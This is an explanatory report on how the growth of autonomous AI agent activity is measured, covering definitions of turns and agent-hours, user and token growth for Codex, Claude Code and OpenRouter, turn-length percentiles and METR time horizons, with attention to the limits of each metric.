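# Growth of autonomous AI agent activity in real deployments

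## What counts as autonomous agent activity and how it is measured

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to act, for example by running code, calling online services or operating a web browser. An agent can open a file, change it and report back, whereas a chatbot answers questions about it. OpenAI released Codex, its agent for coding and other office work, in April 2025, and its competitor Anthropic sells a similar product, Claude Code. People use both for software, documents and data analysis, and sometimes leave them to work for minutes or hours between instructions. How much work do AI agents do without a person directing each step, and how fast is it growing?

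Nobody publishes a single figure for autonomous agent activity. Estimating it requires combining data from company logs, web traffic, business spending and surveys, and the people who compile these data count different things under similar names.

### One task, from request to result

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a small job that illustrates most of the terms needed here. A programmer asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project. Software on the programmer's machine combines this request with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a note of which folders the agent may write to. It sends all of this to a language model through an API, an interface for software rather than for a person in a chat window. The model reads and writes text as tokens, short chunks that providers also count to measure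 usage.

The model first requests to run a command that prints the current README. The software runs the command, adds the result to everything sent so far, and queries the model again. Each such action is a tool call. The loop repeats until the model writes a message to the programmer instead of making another tool call, in this case a note that the diagram is in place. Everything from the programmer's request to that note is one turn, though a turn also ends if the user interrupts. A turn may contain two tool calls or, as Bolin points out, hundreds. When the programmer replies that something is missing from the diagram, a second turn begins. A connected series of turns by one user with one agent is a session, which OpenAI calls a thread. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that the typical session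 has about four turns. Each prompt led to around 10 actions on average, and sometimes over 100.

The duration of a turn is the clock time from when the agent starts to when it stops. Agent-hours are the total working time of all agents, so three agents that run simultaneously for two hours make six agent-hours. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex users inside and outside OpenAI, uses this measure, and one user can therefore log more than 24 agent-hours in a day. The total also depends on which pauses are counted. The study includes pauses of up to 30 minutes between responses and drops longer ones, because an agent that has been silent for longer is usually paused or waiting for its user.

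Both measures differ from human-equivalent task length, which is the time a skilled person would need for the job. An agent might do a day of human work in twenty minutes, or spend an hour on something a person would finish in ten minutes.

Researchers often report turn lengths as percentiles because a few turns run far longer than the rest. The median, or 50th percentile, is the length that about half of turns exceed, and the 99.9th percentile is the length that only about one turn in 1,000 exceeds. A few users who assign very long jobs can raise the 99.9th percentile without changing the median.

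Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed definition of an agent, and takes the use of tools as its test. By that test, counting all Codex use as agent activity and all use of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, as conversation would misclassify some turns in both products. Johnston and colleagues found that 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one external tool in the week before June 11, 2026.

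### Autonomy belongs to a deployment

Autonomy is a property of a deployment, meaning a model used in a particular product by a particular user. The same model can be closely supervised in one deployment and run almost unsupervised in another.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) show this in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* with a thought experiment that varies only the user's role. The model, tools and computer stay the same, and so does the request, which is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

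- An operator does the research, and the agent suggests search queries or summarises a report on request.
- A collaborator splits the plan with the agent and can take over its part at any time.
- A consultant comments on the agent's plan and findings but can no longer take the controls.
- An approver has to step in only when the agent hits a problem it can't resolve alone.
- An observer watches.

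Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision for the developer. In Anthropic's account, the user and the model also help determine it, and Claude Code seems to be an example. By default, it asks the user to approve each action. Users can switch to auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking, and the model sometimes stops to ask the user a question. The developer therefore sets a range, and the level of autonomy varies considerably within it.

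Capability benchmarks are not enough to determine how autonomous an agent is in deployment. They test whether an agent can finish a task, usually with nobody there to interrupt and no real consequences. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and metrics, notes that most evaluations of autonomy nevertheless rely on capability benchmarks.

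Autonomy also differs from the power to change things. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs constantly in the background without supervision but can use only a calculator, so it is highly autonomous but can affect very little. A real weakness of agent-hours as a unit is that an hour of this agent's work counts the same as an hour of work by an agent with access to a company's live systems.

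### The quantity to be explained

The amount of unsupervised work is the product of three factors:

*unsupervised agent-hours = active users × agent-hours per user × share of those hours run without step-by-step approval*

Suppose 1,000 people each run agents for two hours a week, and 20% of those hours are without step-by-step approval. That makes 400 unsupervised agent-hours a week. If the number of users triples, the hours per user rise to three and the unsupervised share rises to 30%, the total becomes 2,700, nearly seven times as much, because the three increases multiply.

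Total agent activity matters because the number of incidents depends on how much agents do as well as how often they fail. If the failure rate halves while activity grows fourfold, incidents double.

The last factor in the formula is a share of hours, whereas published figures usually give a share of sessions or tool calls. If people turn on auto-approve mainly for long jobs, the share of hours will be higher than the share of sessions. "Unsupervised" here means only that nobody approves each step. A person may still be watching, ready to interrupt, or may check the result afterwards. The meaning of "user" is also unclear in some cases, since under the definition Feng and colleagues use, an agent's user can be another agent.

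### Where the figures come from

The most detailed evidence comes from the logs of the companies that run the models. Anthropic used two kinds for its autonomy study. For Claude Code, it can follow a session from start to finish, time each turn and see what ended it, but nearly all of that work is software engineering. Its public API carries traffic from thousands of customers with very different products, but Anthropic can't reliably join separate API requests into sessions, so it analyses one tool call at a time. It also can't tell whether someone at the customer's company reviews the result later, or whether an apparent financial trade is real or part of a test. Sampling by tool call gives extra weight to jobs that need many calls, such as repeated file edits.

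Both companies' studies leave out non-interactive use, where agents probably act with the least human involvement. Anthropic's study of expertise excludes such use of Claude Code, and Anthropic concedes that this is a substantial share of activity. Johnston and colleagues exclude non-interactive turns, such as those in batch scripts, from their running times. The published hours are therefore too low by some unknown amount.

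Then there is the problem of labels. Running time and token counts come straight from the system's records. But whether a person was involved in an action, how long a task would take a human, or whether a session succeeded is usually the judgement of an AI model that has processed the transcript, because privacy rules stop researchers from reading it themselves. How far to trust these judgements depends on the label:

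- **Type of work.** More than 90% of the sessions that Anthropic's classifier labelled as creating or modifying code also showed code changes in automatic records.
- **Human involvement.** When Claude, Anthropic's model, labelled a tool call as having no human involved, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes found a human where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as an upper bound.
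- **Task length.** Johnston and colleagues had a small OpenAI model estimate how long 1,000 programming-contest problems would take a person. The estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers. That is good enough to tell small jobs from big ones, but it is thin support for any exact number of hours, and contest problems are much tidier than office work.

Outsiders can rarely check these measurements and mostly depend on analyses by the companies that sell the agents and choose the questions. One exception was a pilot in spring 2026, when Anthropic let three research groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR, run their own studies on its usage data. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers received only the categories and percentages. They had first tested their questions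 on a public set of chats, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic.

Researchers can also measure agent activity from a customer's own records. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* joins Claude Code records to data from GitHub, where developers store and review code, so its researchers can relate a session to measures of output. But Jellyfish is also a vendor, and its data set is private.

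Web traffic data records agents as visitors to websites, and its main weakness is incomplete coverage. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of sites, estimates that bot traffic overtook human traffic in June 2026, while the security company Thales puts this in 2023. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that no provider can see activity across the whole web, and that detection tools miss agents that imitate human browsing and mistake real visitors for bots. Most bots also aren't agents in the sense used here. According to the security firm HUMAN Security, crawlers that collect training data still make up about two-thirds of AI-driven traffic. The firm found 98.6% of the agent traffic it observed in June 2026 on e-commerce, media and travel sites. Coding agents hardly appear in such data because they work mostly in files and command lines.

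Spending data covers many providers at once but contains even less information about what an agent did. Ramp Economics Lab, the research arm of a company that handles business spending, uses cached tokens as a proxy for agentic use. This is probably because an agent's software, as in the README example, resends the whole growing conversation at each step, and the provider can reuse, or cache, its earlier computation for the part that hasn't changed. Long chats also produce cached tokens, so the proxy is rough. Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, instead reasons that agents working around the clock would spread token use evenly over the week. A drop at weekends suggests that employees start most of the work, but it can't show how closely they follow it, since an agent started on a weekday may still run for three hours with no one approving anything.

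Surveys reach people the logs miss, including those who don't use agents. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports on 1,260 social scientists, of whom 81% had tried chatbots in their research and only 20% had adopted coding agents. A provider couldn't calculate that 20% from its own logs, because it doesn't know how many social scientists there are or how they use rival products. In interviews, people can also explain why they trust an agent and who checks its work. But few people could say how many tool calls their agent made last week, and those who agree to take part may be keener on AI than their colleagues.

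Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, face the same difficulty with the use of AI inside AI companies. They conclude that no single metric is enough and prefer to interpret several together. For instance, an increase in AI use for high-stakes decisions is much more worrying if defects in AI-generated work rise too. Only the companies can supply some of the information they want to track, such as lists of what AI systems have permission to do.

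### Averages in a growing population

An average can mislead even with perfect data. Johnston and colleagues found that the average engineer with a business account produced 26.8% of their output tokens in Codex and the rest in ChatGPT, but Codex accounted for 88.3% of the group's total output tokens. The first figure gives every engineer equal weight, including the many who never open Codex, so it better describes the typical engineer. The second gives more weight to heavy users, who favour Codex, and is a better measure of the amount of agent work.

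Growth adds a further trap, the composition effect: a change in an average that comes from a change in who is counted, without a matching change in anyone's behaviour. Take an invented product with 100 users who auto-approve 30% of their sessions. Some months later these users auto-approve 40%, and 300 equally active newcomers have joined, who do so in 20% of theirs. With ten sessions per user, the numbers come out like this:

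| Group | Users | Sessions | Share auto-approved | Auto-approved sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original users, at first | 100 | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| Original users, later | 100 | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| Newcomers, later | 300 | 3,000 | 20% | 600 |
| Everyone, later | 400 | 4,000 | 25% | 1,000 |

The average falls from 30% to 25% even though no one has become more cautious and the number of auto-approved sessions has more than tripled.

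Something like this may well be affecting the real figures. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and Anthropic gives that growth as one possible reason the tool's longest turns got somewhat shorter over the same weeks. Researchers can partly address the problem by comparing users with different amounts of experience or by following the same people over time. Neither method fully solves it, because people who stay with an agent for hundreds of sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

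## Growth in users and in the volume of agent work

Johnston and colleagues found that the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026. At that pace, the number doubles about every two months. The amount of work these users handed over to Codex is harder to measure, and the result depends heavily on whether one counts people or tokens.

### The design of the Codex study

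Johnston and colleagues compare three populations: individual users with free or paid personal accounts, organisational users whose employers have a business plan, and OpenAI's own staff. Staff are treated separately because they have no usage limits, they share training and tips, and their managers encourage them to use agents. The researchers treat staff as a preview of agent use with few obstacles, but concede that OpenAI isn't a typical workplace. Staff are an unusual case even as a preview, because so much of OpenAI's work is software and research, where agents caught on first.

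For each population, the researchers compare Codex with ChatGPT over the preceding 28 days by calculating the share of active users who opened Codex and the share of output tokens (those a model generates) that came from it. Several results are based on samples: 3% of users for growth by type of user, 4% of outside users for the kinds of task, and 0.1% of individual accounts for estimates of task size. Results by job title cover only firms with good records of employees' jobs.

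To find out whether growth came mainly from programmers, the researchers had an automated classifier label each request as software development, other work or personal use. They then gave each user the label that appeared most often in that user's requests over 30 days. In a check on a small sample of employees, over 90% of engineers were classified as developers and over 90% of sales staff as general knowledge workers. The labels describe what people ask for, not their profession, so an accountant who uses Codex mainly to write scripts counts as a developer.

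The Next Web, a technology news site, points out that OpenAI has a financial interest in Codex. That is probably little reason to doubt the count of weekly users, which is simple to compute. It matters more for the results that depend on choices about whom to count and from what date.

### Non-developers and the low starting base

The largest reported growth is among non-developers, meaning users whose requests are mostly for something other than software work. From August 2025 to early June 2026, their number rose 137-fold among individual users and 189-fold among organisational users, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026).

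These multiples are so large in large part because the starting number was small. Codex began as a command-line tool open to a limited set of users, and desktop apps, access for people on free plans and an update aimed at office work came later. OpenAI did not publish the August count with the growth figures, but it can be roughly estimated. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports more than 5 million weekly users at the start of June, about 20% of them knowledge workers, or around a million people. Dividing that by 137 or 189 gives roughly 5,000 to 7,000 people in August 2025. The true figure could differ quite a bit, because non-developers also include personal users and the two sources may count active users over different periods. Still, a 3% sample of a group that small contains only a couple of hundred people, so the exact multiples deserve little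 weight.

The growth figures may also be too high. For this comparison, Johnston and colleagues labeled each user based on requests from the 30 days before June 11, 2026. Someone who tried Codex in August 2025 and gave up by the following spring would have no requests in that period, and so no label. If the researchers left such people out of the August count, that count is too low, which overstates growth for both developers and non-developers.

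Inside OpenAI, non-developer use rose only 12-fold, from a much higher base. The Next Web reports that roughly 40% of all staff already used Codex in August 2025, and nearly 98% did by the time of the study.

The same contrast between fast growth and low use appears among OpenAI's large customers. *Enterprise signals*, OpenAI's series on how companies use its products, reports that the number of weekly Codex users in legal jobs grew 108-fold from February 2026, compared with fivefold among engineers. Yet in the organisations that Johnston and colleagues studied, the average legal worker who used either product generated 1.9% of their output tokens in Codex, and most hadn't opened it.

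### A small share of users, a large share of output

In June 2026 Codex had a small share of users outside OpenAI and a much larger share of output:

| Population | Share of active users who used Codex | Codex share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual users | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisational users | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | nearly all | 99.8% |

The average individual Codex user gets about 20 times as much output from Codex as the average individual user gets from ChatGPT, and possibly more. If 1,000 individual users generate 1,000 units of output in total, at most ten of them use Codex, which produces 165 units, or at least 16.5 per Codex user. ChatGPT produces the other 835 units, or less than one per person. The same calculation for organisations gives a ratio of about ten.

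Codex users generate more tokens than chat users partly because an agent writes commands, edits and notes at every step, whereas a chatbot typically writes one answer per message. Codex users also hand over larger jobs. A quarter of the individual users sampled in May 2026 had given it at least one that would take a person more than eight hours. Another reason is that people who already relied heavily on AI were probably quicker to try Codex, and they would generate a lot of tokens with any tool. The study can't separate these explanations, so it would be a mistake to multiply today's output per Codex user by the number of people who still only chat.

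Codex produced 17.6% of all output tokens among legal workers in organisations, but the average legal worker generated only 1.9% of their output tokens in Codex. Engineers show the same kind of gap between the group total and the average member. The gap is smaller at OpenAI, where nearly everyone uses Codex. The average employee there generates more than 85% of their output tokens in Codex, compared with 99.8% for the company as a whole.

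Growth is also uneven across companies. Each month, OpenAI ranks its enterprise customers by output tokens per active user and compares the top 10% with firms near the middle. The top group generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user as the middle group in January 2026 and 8.3 times as many in June. Use at firms near the middle grew too, but only by a factor of 1.9 to 2.8 over the past year, depending on the industry. Because OpenAI redraws the groups every month, this doesn't establish that the same firms keep increasing their lead. But total enterprise use can rise sharply while a firm in the middle sees fairly modest growth.

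Even so, 17.3% of organisational users is a large increase from August 2025, when the share was just above zero, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time*. Use can also rise quickly in departments that start late. In OpenAI functions such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of output tokens rose from close to zero in January 2026 to about 20% by early April, then to roughly 75% within a month. But this happened during a company-wide push with training sessions and regular feedback, which most employers haven't attempted.

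### User counts since June

By July 21, 2026, OpenAI was reporting more than 10 million weekly users of its agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). This count included users of ChatGPT Work, a product for multi-step office tasks launched less than two weeks earlier, so it isn't directly comparable with the 5 million reported seven weeks before, in June, which covered only Codex. Some of the new users must have come because OpenAI offered an agent to people who already used ChatGPT, and many may have been trying it for the first time. A weekly user is anyone who used the product at least once that week, whether for one small request or forty hours of agent work.

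According to an OpenAI report on the European Union, covered in Webindia123's *OpenAI flags AI adoption gap in Europe* (2026), weekly use of agents at small and medium-sized businesses rose more than eightfold between early May and October 5. Use grew more than fivefold in every member state, with the largest increase, 12.1-fold, in Belgium. This is better evidence of broad uptake than a single global total, because one or two large markets can't account for it. However, ChatGPT Work launched in the middle of this period, so the eightfold rise reflects both the spread of existing tools and the arrival of a new one.

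By the end of September, Codex and ChatGPT Work produced more than half of the output tokens at EU firms with ChatGPT Business or Enterprise accounts. The share in September ranged from 22% in Slovenia to 85% in Lithuania. In countries this small, a few heavy users may shift the share a lot, so the ranking is a poor guide to how many workers there use agents. Of the top 10% of businesses worldwide by output tokens per user, nearly 10% were in the EU and around 65% were in North America.

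Public code offers a partial check that doesn't depend on a vendor's logs. Coding agents often leave traces on GitHub, such as a credit as co-author of a change. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 129,134 projects for such traces and estimated that 15.85% to 22.60% had adopted coding agents. The estimate predates most of the growth in Codex during 2026, so the share is probably higher now. A project can count as an adopter even if people still write most of its changes. Some agent work also leaves no trace, because developers can remove the credit.

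### Tokens used by agents and by people

OpenRouter lets developers send requests to models from many companies through a single API. a16z's *The State of AI* reported that it served more than 5 million developers and offered over 300 models. OpenRouter can therefore compare use by agents and by people across competing models, whereas OpenAI has data only on its own.

Agents overtook people in token use on OpenRouter on February 6, 2026, and were using about seven times as many tokens as people by the last week of September, according to OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026). In October the platform handled 790 trillion tokens, nearly 25 times January's total. Agents' share of tokens rose from 8% to 76% in the year to October, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026).

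OpenRouter distinguishes agent use from human use by behaviour. Each customer's software identifies itself with an API key, a kind of password, and every month OpenRouter labels each key as agentic, human or mixed. It looks at signals such as how often the key's requests involve tool calls, how many turns its conversations have and how quickly one request follows another. *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans* (2026), a commentary on the figures, says that OpenRouter combines seven signals into a score using unpublished weights, so outsiders can't reproduce it.

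The method seems reasonable for separating a busy coding agent from a person typing into a chat window, but it is less reliable for cases in between. A developer who chats and runs an agent through one key gets a single label for both. If a slight shift in that developer's habits changes the label from mixed to agentic, all of the key's tokens move to the agentic category. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because long conversations with many tool calls use a lot of tokens, so keys with these features will tend to be the biggest consumers.

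A larger problem is that OpenRouter's users aren't typical of people who use AI. Most people who chat with an AI do it in an app such as ChatGPT, and those conversations don't pass through OpenRouter. Its customers are mainly developers, who are far more likely than the general public to run agents, and they lean towards open-weight models, which anyone can download. When OpenRouter handled around 28 trillion tokens a week, its traffic was only about 1% of the world's total. In one week in August, a single application, Hermes Agent, used nearly as many tokens as the other 49 applications on OpenRouter's list combined.

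OpenRouter's figures are evidence that developers who buy model access through it have moved rapidly to agents. They don't establish that agents now account for most AI use worldwide, and the 16.5% share among OpenAI's individual users suggests that they don't. SaaStr, a publication about business software, argues that the OpenRouter data are a fair proxy for global trends because half of the volume comes from outside the United States, but this geographical spread doesn't make up for the missing chat users.

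### Why tokens overstate growth in work

OpenRouter counts every token that a model receives or generates, including the conversation so far, which an agent resends at each step. As jobs get longer, token counts therefore grow faster than the amount of work. If an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files and adds 1,000 at each step, a ten-step job sends the model 145,000 tokens in total. A twenty-step job sends 390,000, or 2.7 times as many for twice the steps, though it adds only 10,000 more tokens of new text.

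In September 2026, just under 90% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter were cached repeats of earlier text. The University of Washington's *SyFI TraceLab* reports higher rates in two sets of coding-agent records, 95.2% and 96.2% of the input.

The breakdown changes the comparison with people. The figures below follow from OpenRouter's September percentages, with the total for human keys set to 100:

| Type of token | Agentic keys | Human keys |
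|---|---|---|
| Cached input | almost 630 | under 40 |
| New input | about 70 | over 50 |
| Output and reasoning | about 7 | about 12 |
| Total | about 700 | 100 |

Agents' sevenfold lead over people consists almost entirely of repeated text. Agents lead only slightly, if at all, in new input, and models generate more text for people than for agents. The sevenfold ratio therefore can't be read as a ratio of work done. Nor does the larger amount of text generated for people prove that they get more done, since a short command from an agent may change an entire database and a long chat answer may go unread.

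Repeated text can also inflate growth rates. Rijo (2026), in *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops*, reported that agents' token use on OpenRouter rose about 14-fold between February and August, when more than 85% of their tokens were cached. In January the cached share had been closer to 60%. If it was still about 60% in February, uncached tokens grew only about fivefold. New text may have grown faster than that, because providers also got better at caching and some of the text they processed afresh in January was repeated too. Even fivefold growth exceeds the 2.8-fold rise in people's total tokens that *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans* reports for the same six months.

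Johnston and colleagues avoid the problem of repeated input by counting only output tokens, but output can also grow without more work getting done. A model that reasons at greater length can generate more tokens for the same job, and so can an agent that keeps retrying a failed step. Between November 2025 and June 2026, median output tokens per person at OpenAI rose 56-fold in research and 13-fold in legal. Much of the increase came from moving the same people from a chatbot to an agent, which writes far more as it works. OpenAI's lawyers are unlikely to have been doing 13 times as much legal work. OpenAI calls tokens an imperfect measure of business value but a useful proxy for how much work employees ask AI to do.

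Spending is another measure of growth, and it has risen much more slowly than token use. Paid token use on OpenRouter rose 44-fold between the weeks of January 5 and November 16, 2026, while spending rose 7.6-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). The average price per token fell by 83%. Part of that fall reflects more repeated text, because cached tokens are cheap. Customers are probably also getting the same work done for less money, in which case spending understates the growth. Work on the platform, by agents and people together, most likely grew by an amount between the two figures.

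## How long agents work between human inputs

Anthropic can directly measure how long Claude Code works before a person steps in again, which user and token counts indicate poorly. The typical turn lasts under a minute and has hardly changed, while the very longest turns nearly doubled in length in about three months.

### Turn length in Claude Code

In its February 2026 autonomy study, Anthropic measured the length of each turn, from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The data cover all interactive use of Claude Code, with a seven-day rolling average for the longest turns. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Over the same period, the median stayed around 45 seconds, always between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the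 99th was about as stable.

Anthropic focuses on the longest turns because they come from the most ambitious uses and may indicate where autonomy is heading. That seems reasonable, but the claim that Claude Code "works twice as long as it used to" is false for roughly 99% of turns.

Turns may have grown longer among established users even though the median stayed flat, because the composition effect could have offset the increase. Short turns are also compatible with heavy use. Anthropic's later study of Claude Code reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

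After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, and the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes when Anthropic published its findings. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons: the user base doubled, and people returning from the holidays switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work tasks. It thinks the most likely cause is a mix of these and other factors it hasn't identified. If hobby projects did lengthen turns over the holidays, part of the near doubling in turn length by early January was seasonal, but not all of it, because the rise began in the autumn.

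### More work in less time

The length of a turn depends on how fast the agent works as well as how much it has to do. For example, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models operate a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulated timings. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

Suppose each model attempts 100 of these tasks and its score is the percentage it completes. GPT-5.6 Sol would complete about 66 tasks in 125 hours, and GPT-6 Astra would complete about 73 in 67 hours. The newer model would complete about twice as many tasks per hour, but its running time would be shorter by nearly half. Anyone who measured autonomy by running time would conclude that autonomy had fallen.

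Speed can change even when the model stays the same. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times as quickly. A 20-minute turn split evenly between generating text and waiting for software tests would take 14 minutes in this mode, because only the text generation speeds up. Subagents, helper agents that the main agent starts for parts of a job, also shorten turns. Three 20-minute tasks that take an hour one after another take about 20 minutes when subagents do them at the same time.

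Harder tasks lengthen turns, while faster models shorten them, and Anthropic can observe only the net effect. If Claude became faster during autumn 2025, the work done in each of the longest turns grew by more than their length, which nearly doubled.

Better models can also reduce the time a person has to put in. METR's pilot experiment *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight.

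### Longer turns in spring 2026

Anthropic's series ends in February 2026. Jellyfish Research has figures for the following months, based on Claude Code data from companies that use Jellyfish's analytics. The median duration was one minute, the 95th percentile was 8 minutes, the 99th was 27 and the 99.9th was 94. Jellyfish calls these durations sessions in one place, but they are probably turns, because they match its separate figures for turns.

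The 99.9th percentile is about twice Anthropic's January figure. It would be a mistake to read this as a further doubling, because Jellyfish's customers may use Claude Code quite differently from the general user base. The two also measure turns differently:

- Jellyfish counts in whole minutes, with a minimum of one. Its median therefore means only that at least half of all turns fell into the shortest possible category.
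- It ends a turn at the person's next input, whereas Anthropic stops the clock when the agent stops. Some of Jellyfish's minutes may belong to agents that had already finished.
- It hasn't separated out automated runs that no one started by hand, and these could be among the longest.

Time spent waiting also inflates the figures. In a small sample of the longest runs, Jellyfish found one agent that had run for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process, and another that was running a scheduled check every ten minutes and producing nothing.

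Jellyfish nevertheless concludes that long-running agents are more productive, because turns above the 99.9th percentile led to about 20 times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) as turns below the 90th. But Jellyfish's percentiles also imply that the longest turns lasted at least 94 minutes, while those below the 90th averaged at most about four, a difference of at least about 23 times. If the turns that Jellyfish could link to code changes had similar lengths, the longest produced no more commits per minute than the short ones.

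Long turns add a lot to total running time. In 1,000 turns that matched Jellyfish's percentiles, the ten longest would total at least 337 minutes, and the 500 shortest would total 500 minutes. A rise in the extreme percentiles can therefore substantially increase the time agents work unattended, even if the typical turn stays the same length.

### The size of the tasks people request

An agent's running time depends on both its speed and the task's difficulty, so it is useful to estimate how long each task would take a person. Johnston and colleagues did this for Codex, using a random 0.1% of individual accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data. They used gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to estimate how many minutes of hands-on work an experienced person would need without AI, with instructions to exclude waiting, approvals, software builds and the agent's own running time.

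In December 2025, 35.4% of active users in the sample made at least one request judged to need an hour or more of human work. By May 2026, 70.2% did. Over the same period, the share who made at least one request judged to need more than eight hours of human work rose from 2.1% to 25.6%, a twelvefold increase from December and a nearly tenfold increase from the start of 2026.

These are shares of users, not of requests. A user who asks for one eight-hour job and 200 small fixes in a month counts the same as someone who asks only for eight-hour jobs. The share of requests that were that large could therefore be far smaller than 25.6%.

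The share of users who request at least one eight-hour job can also grow simply because people send more requests. If one request in 100 is an eight-hour job, someone who makes two requests a month has a 2% chance of making at least one that large, and someone who makes 30 has a 26% chance. These percentages nearly match the December and May figures, even though the example assumes no change in the kind of work people ask for.

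Greater use is probably not the whole explanation, though, because the one-hour and eight-hour shares rose by very different amounts. If all users were alike and the mix of requests stayed the same, users would have had to send about 2.8 times as many requests to raise the one-hour share from 35.4% to 70.2%. That would have raised the eight-hour share from 2.1% to only about 6%. Real users differ a lot, so this isn't conclusive, but it suggests that requests became larger as well as more numerous.

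OpenAI calls the estimates directional rather than exact. In the test on programming-contest problems, gpt-5-mini tended to predict longer times than the fastest solvers needed. Johnston and colleagues attribute this partly to the solvers being competitive programmers, who are unusually quick. If the model overestimates ordinary work too, some of the "eight-hour" requests would have taken less than eight hours. The test also can't show how accurate the model is for tasks of about eight hours, because contest problems are much shorter. A consistent error would affect both December and May, so the increase between them is more reliable than the level in either month.

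Users tend to begin with the largest piece of work. The first turn of a session was more than twice as likely as the fourth to contain a request for work estimated to take a person over an hour, which suggests that people hand over a broad job and then ask for corrections. The estimates cover what users asked for, not whether Codex completed it, so someone who requests an entire application and gives up on the broken result still counts towards the 25.6%.

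### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known result is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which a model succeeds half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method METR used until recently. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It used estimates for tasks that lacked reliable times. It then ran each AI agent six times on every task, fitted a curve for the chance of success against human time, and found the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

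A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that horizons grew from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, states that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra reach about one human work week and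 that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

A work week is a rounded figure, and there are good reasons not to rely on exact values. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged that relatively few tasks in this earlier set were still too hard for the newest models, and METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. The November update includes much longer tasks, which should help, but long tasks are also the hardest to time.

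The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the earlier analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere between 17 and 92 hours.

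Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates how difficulty for AI changes with human time, from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

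METR's time horizon of hours or days and the median turn of 45 seconds measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that people use little of what agents can do. The horizon is based on how long a task would take a person, and METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR's tests also have no user to interrupt or answer questions. In real use, a question from Claude ends the turn and can split one job into several turns. Claude asks such questions more than twice as often on the hardest jobs as on the easiest ones.

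Anthropic describes an incident in which tens of thousands of training jobs began crashing after an upgrade. An engineer asked Claude to investigate, and in about two hours it found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken people two to three days, but Claude Code's logs would record at most two hours of running time, possibly spread over several turns.

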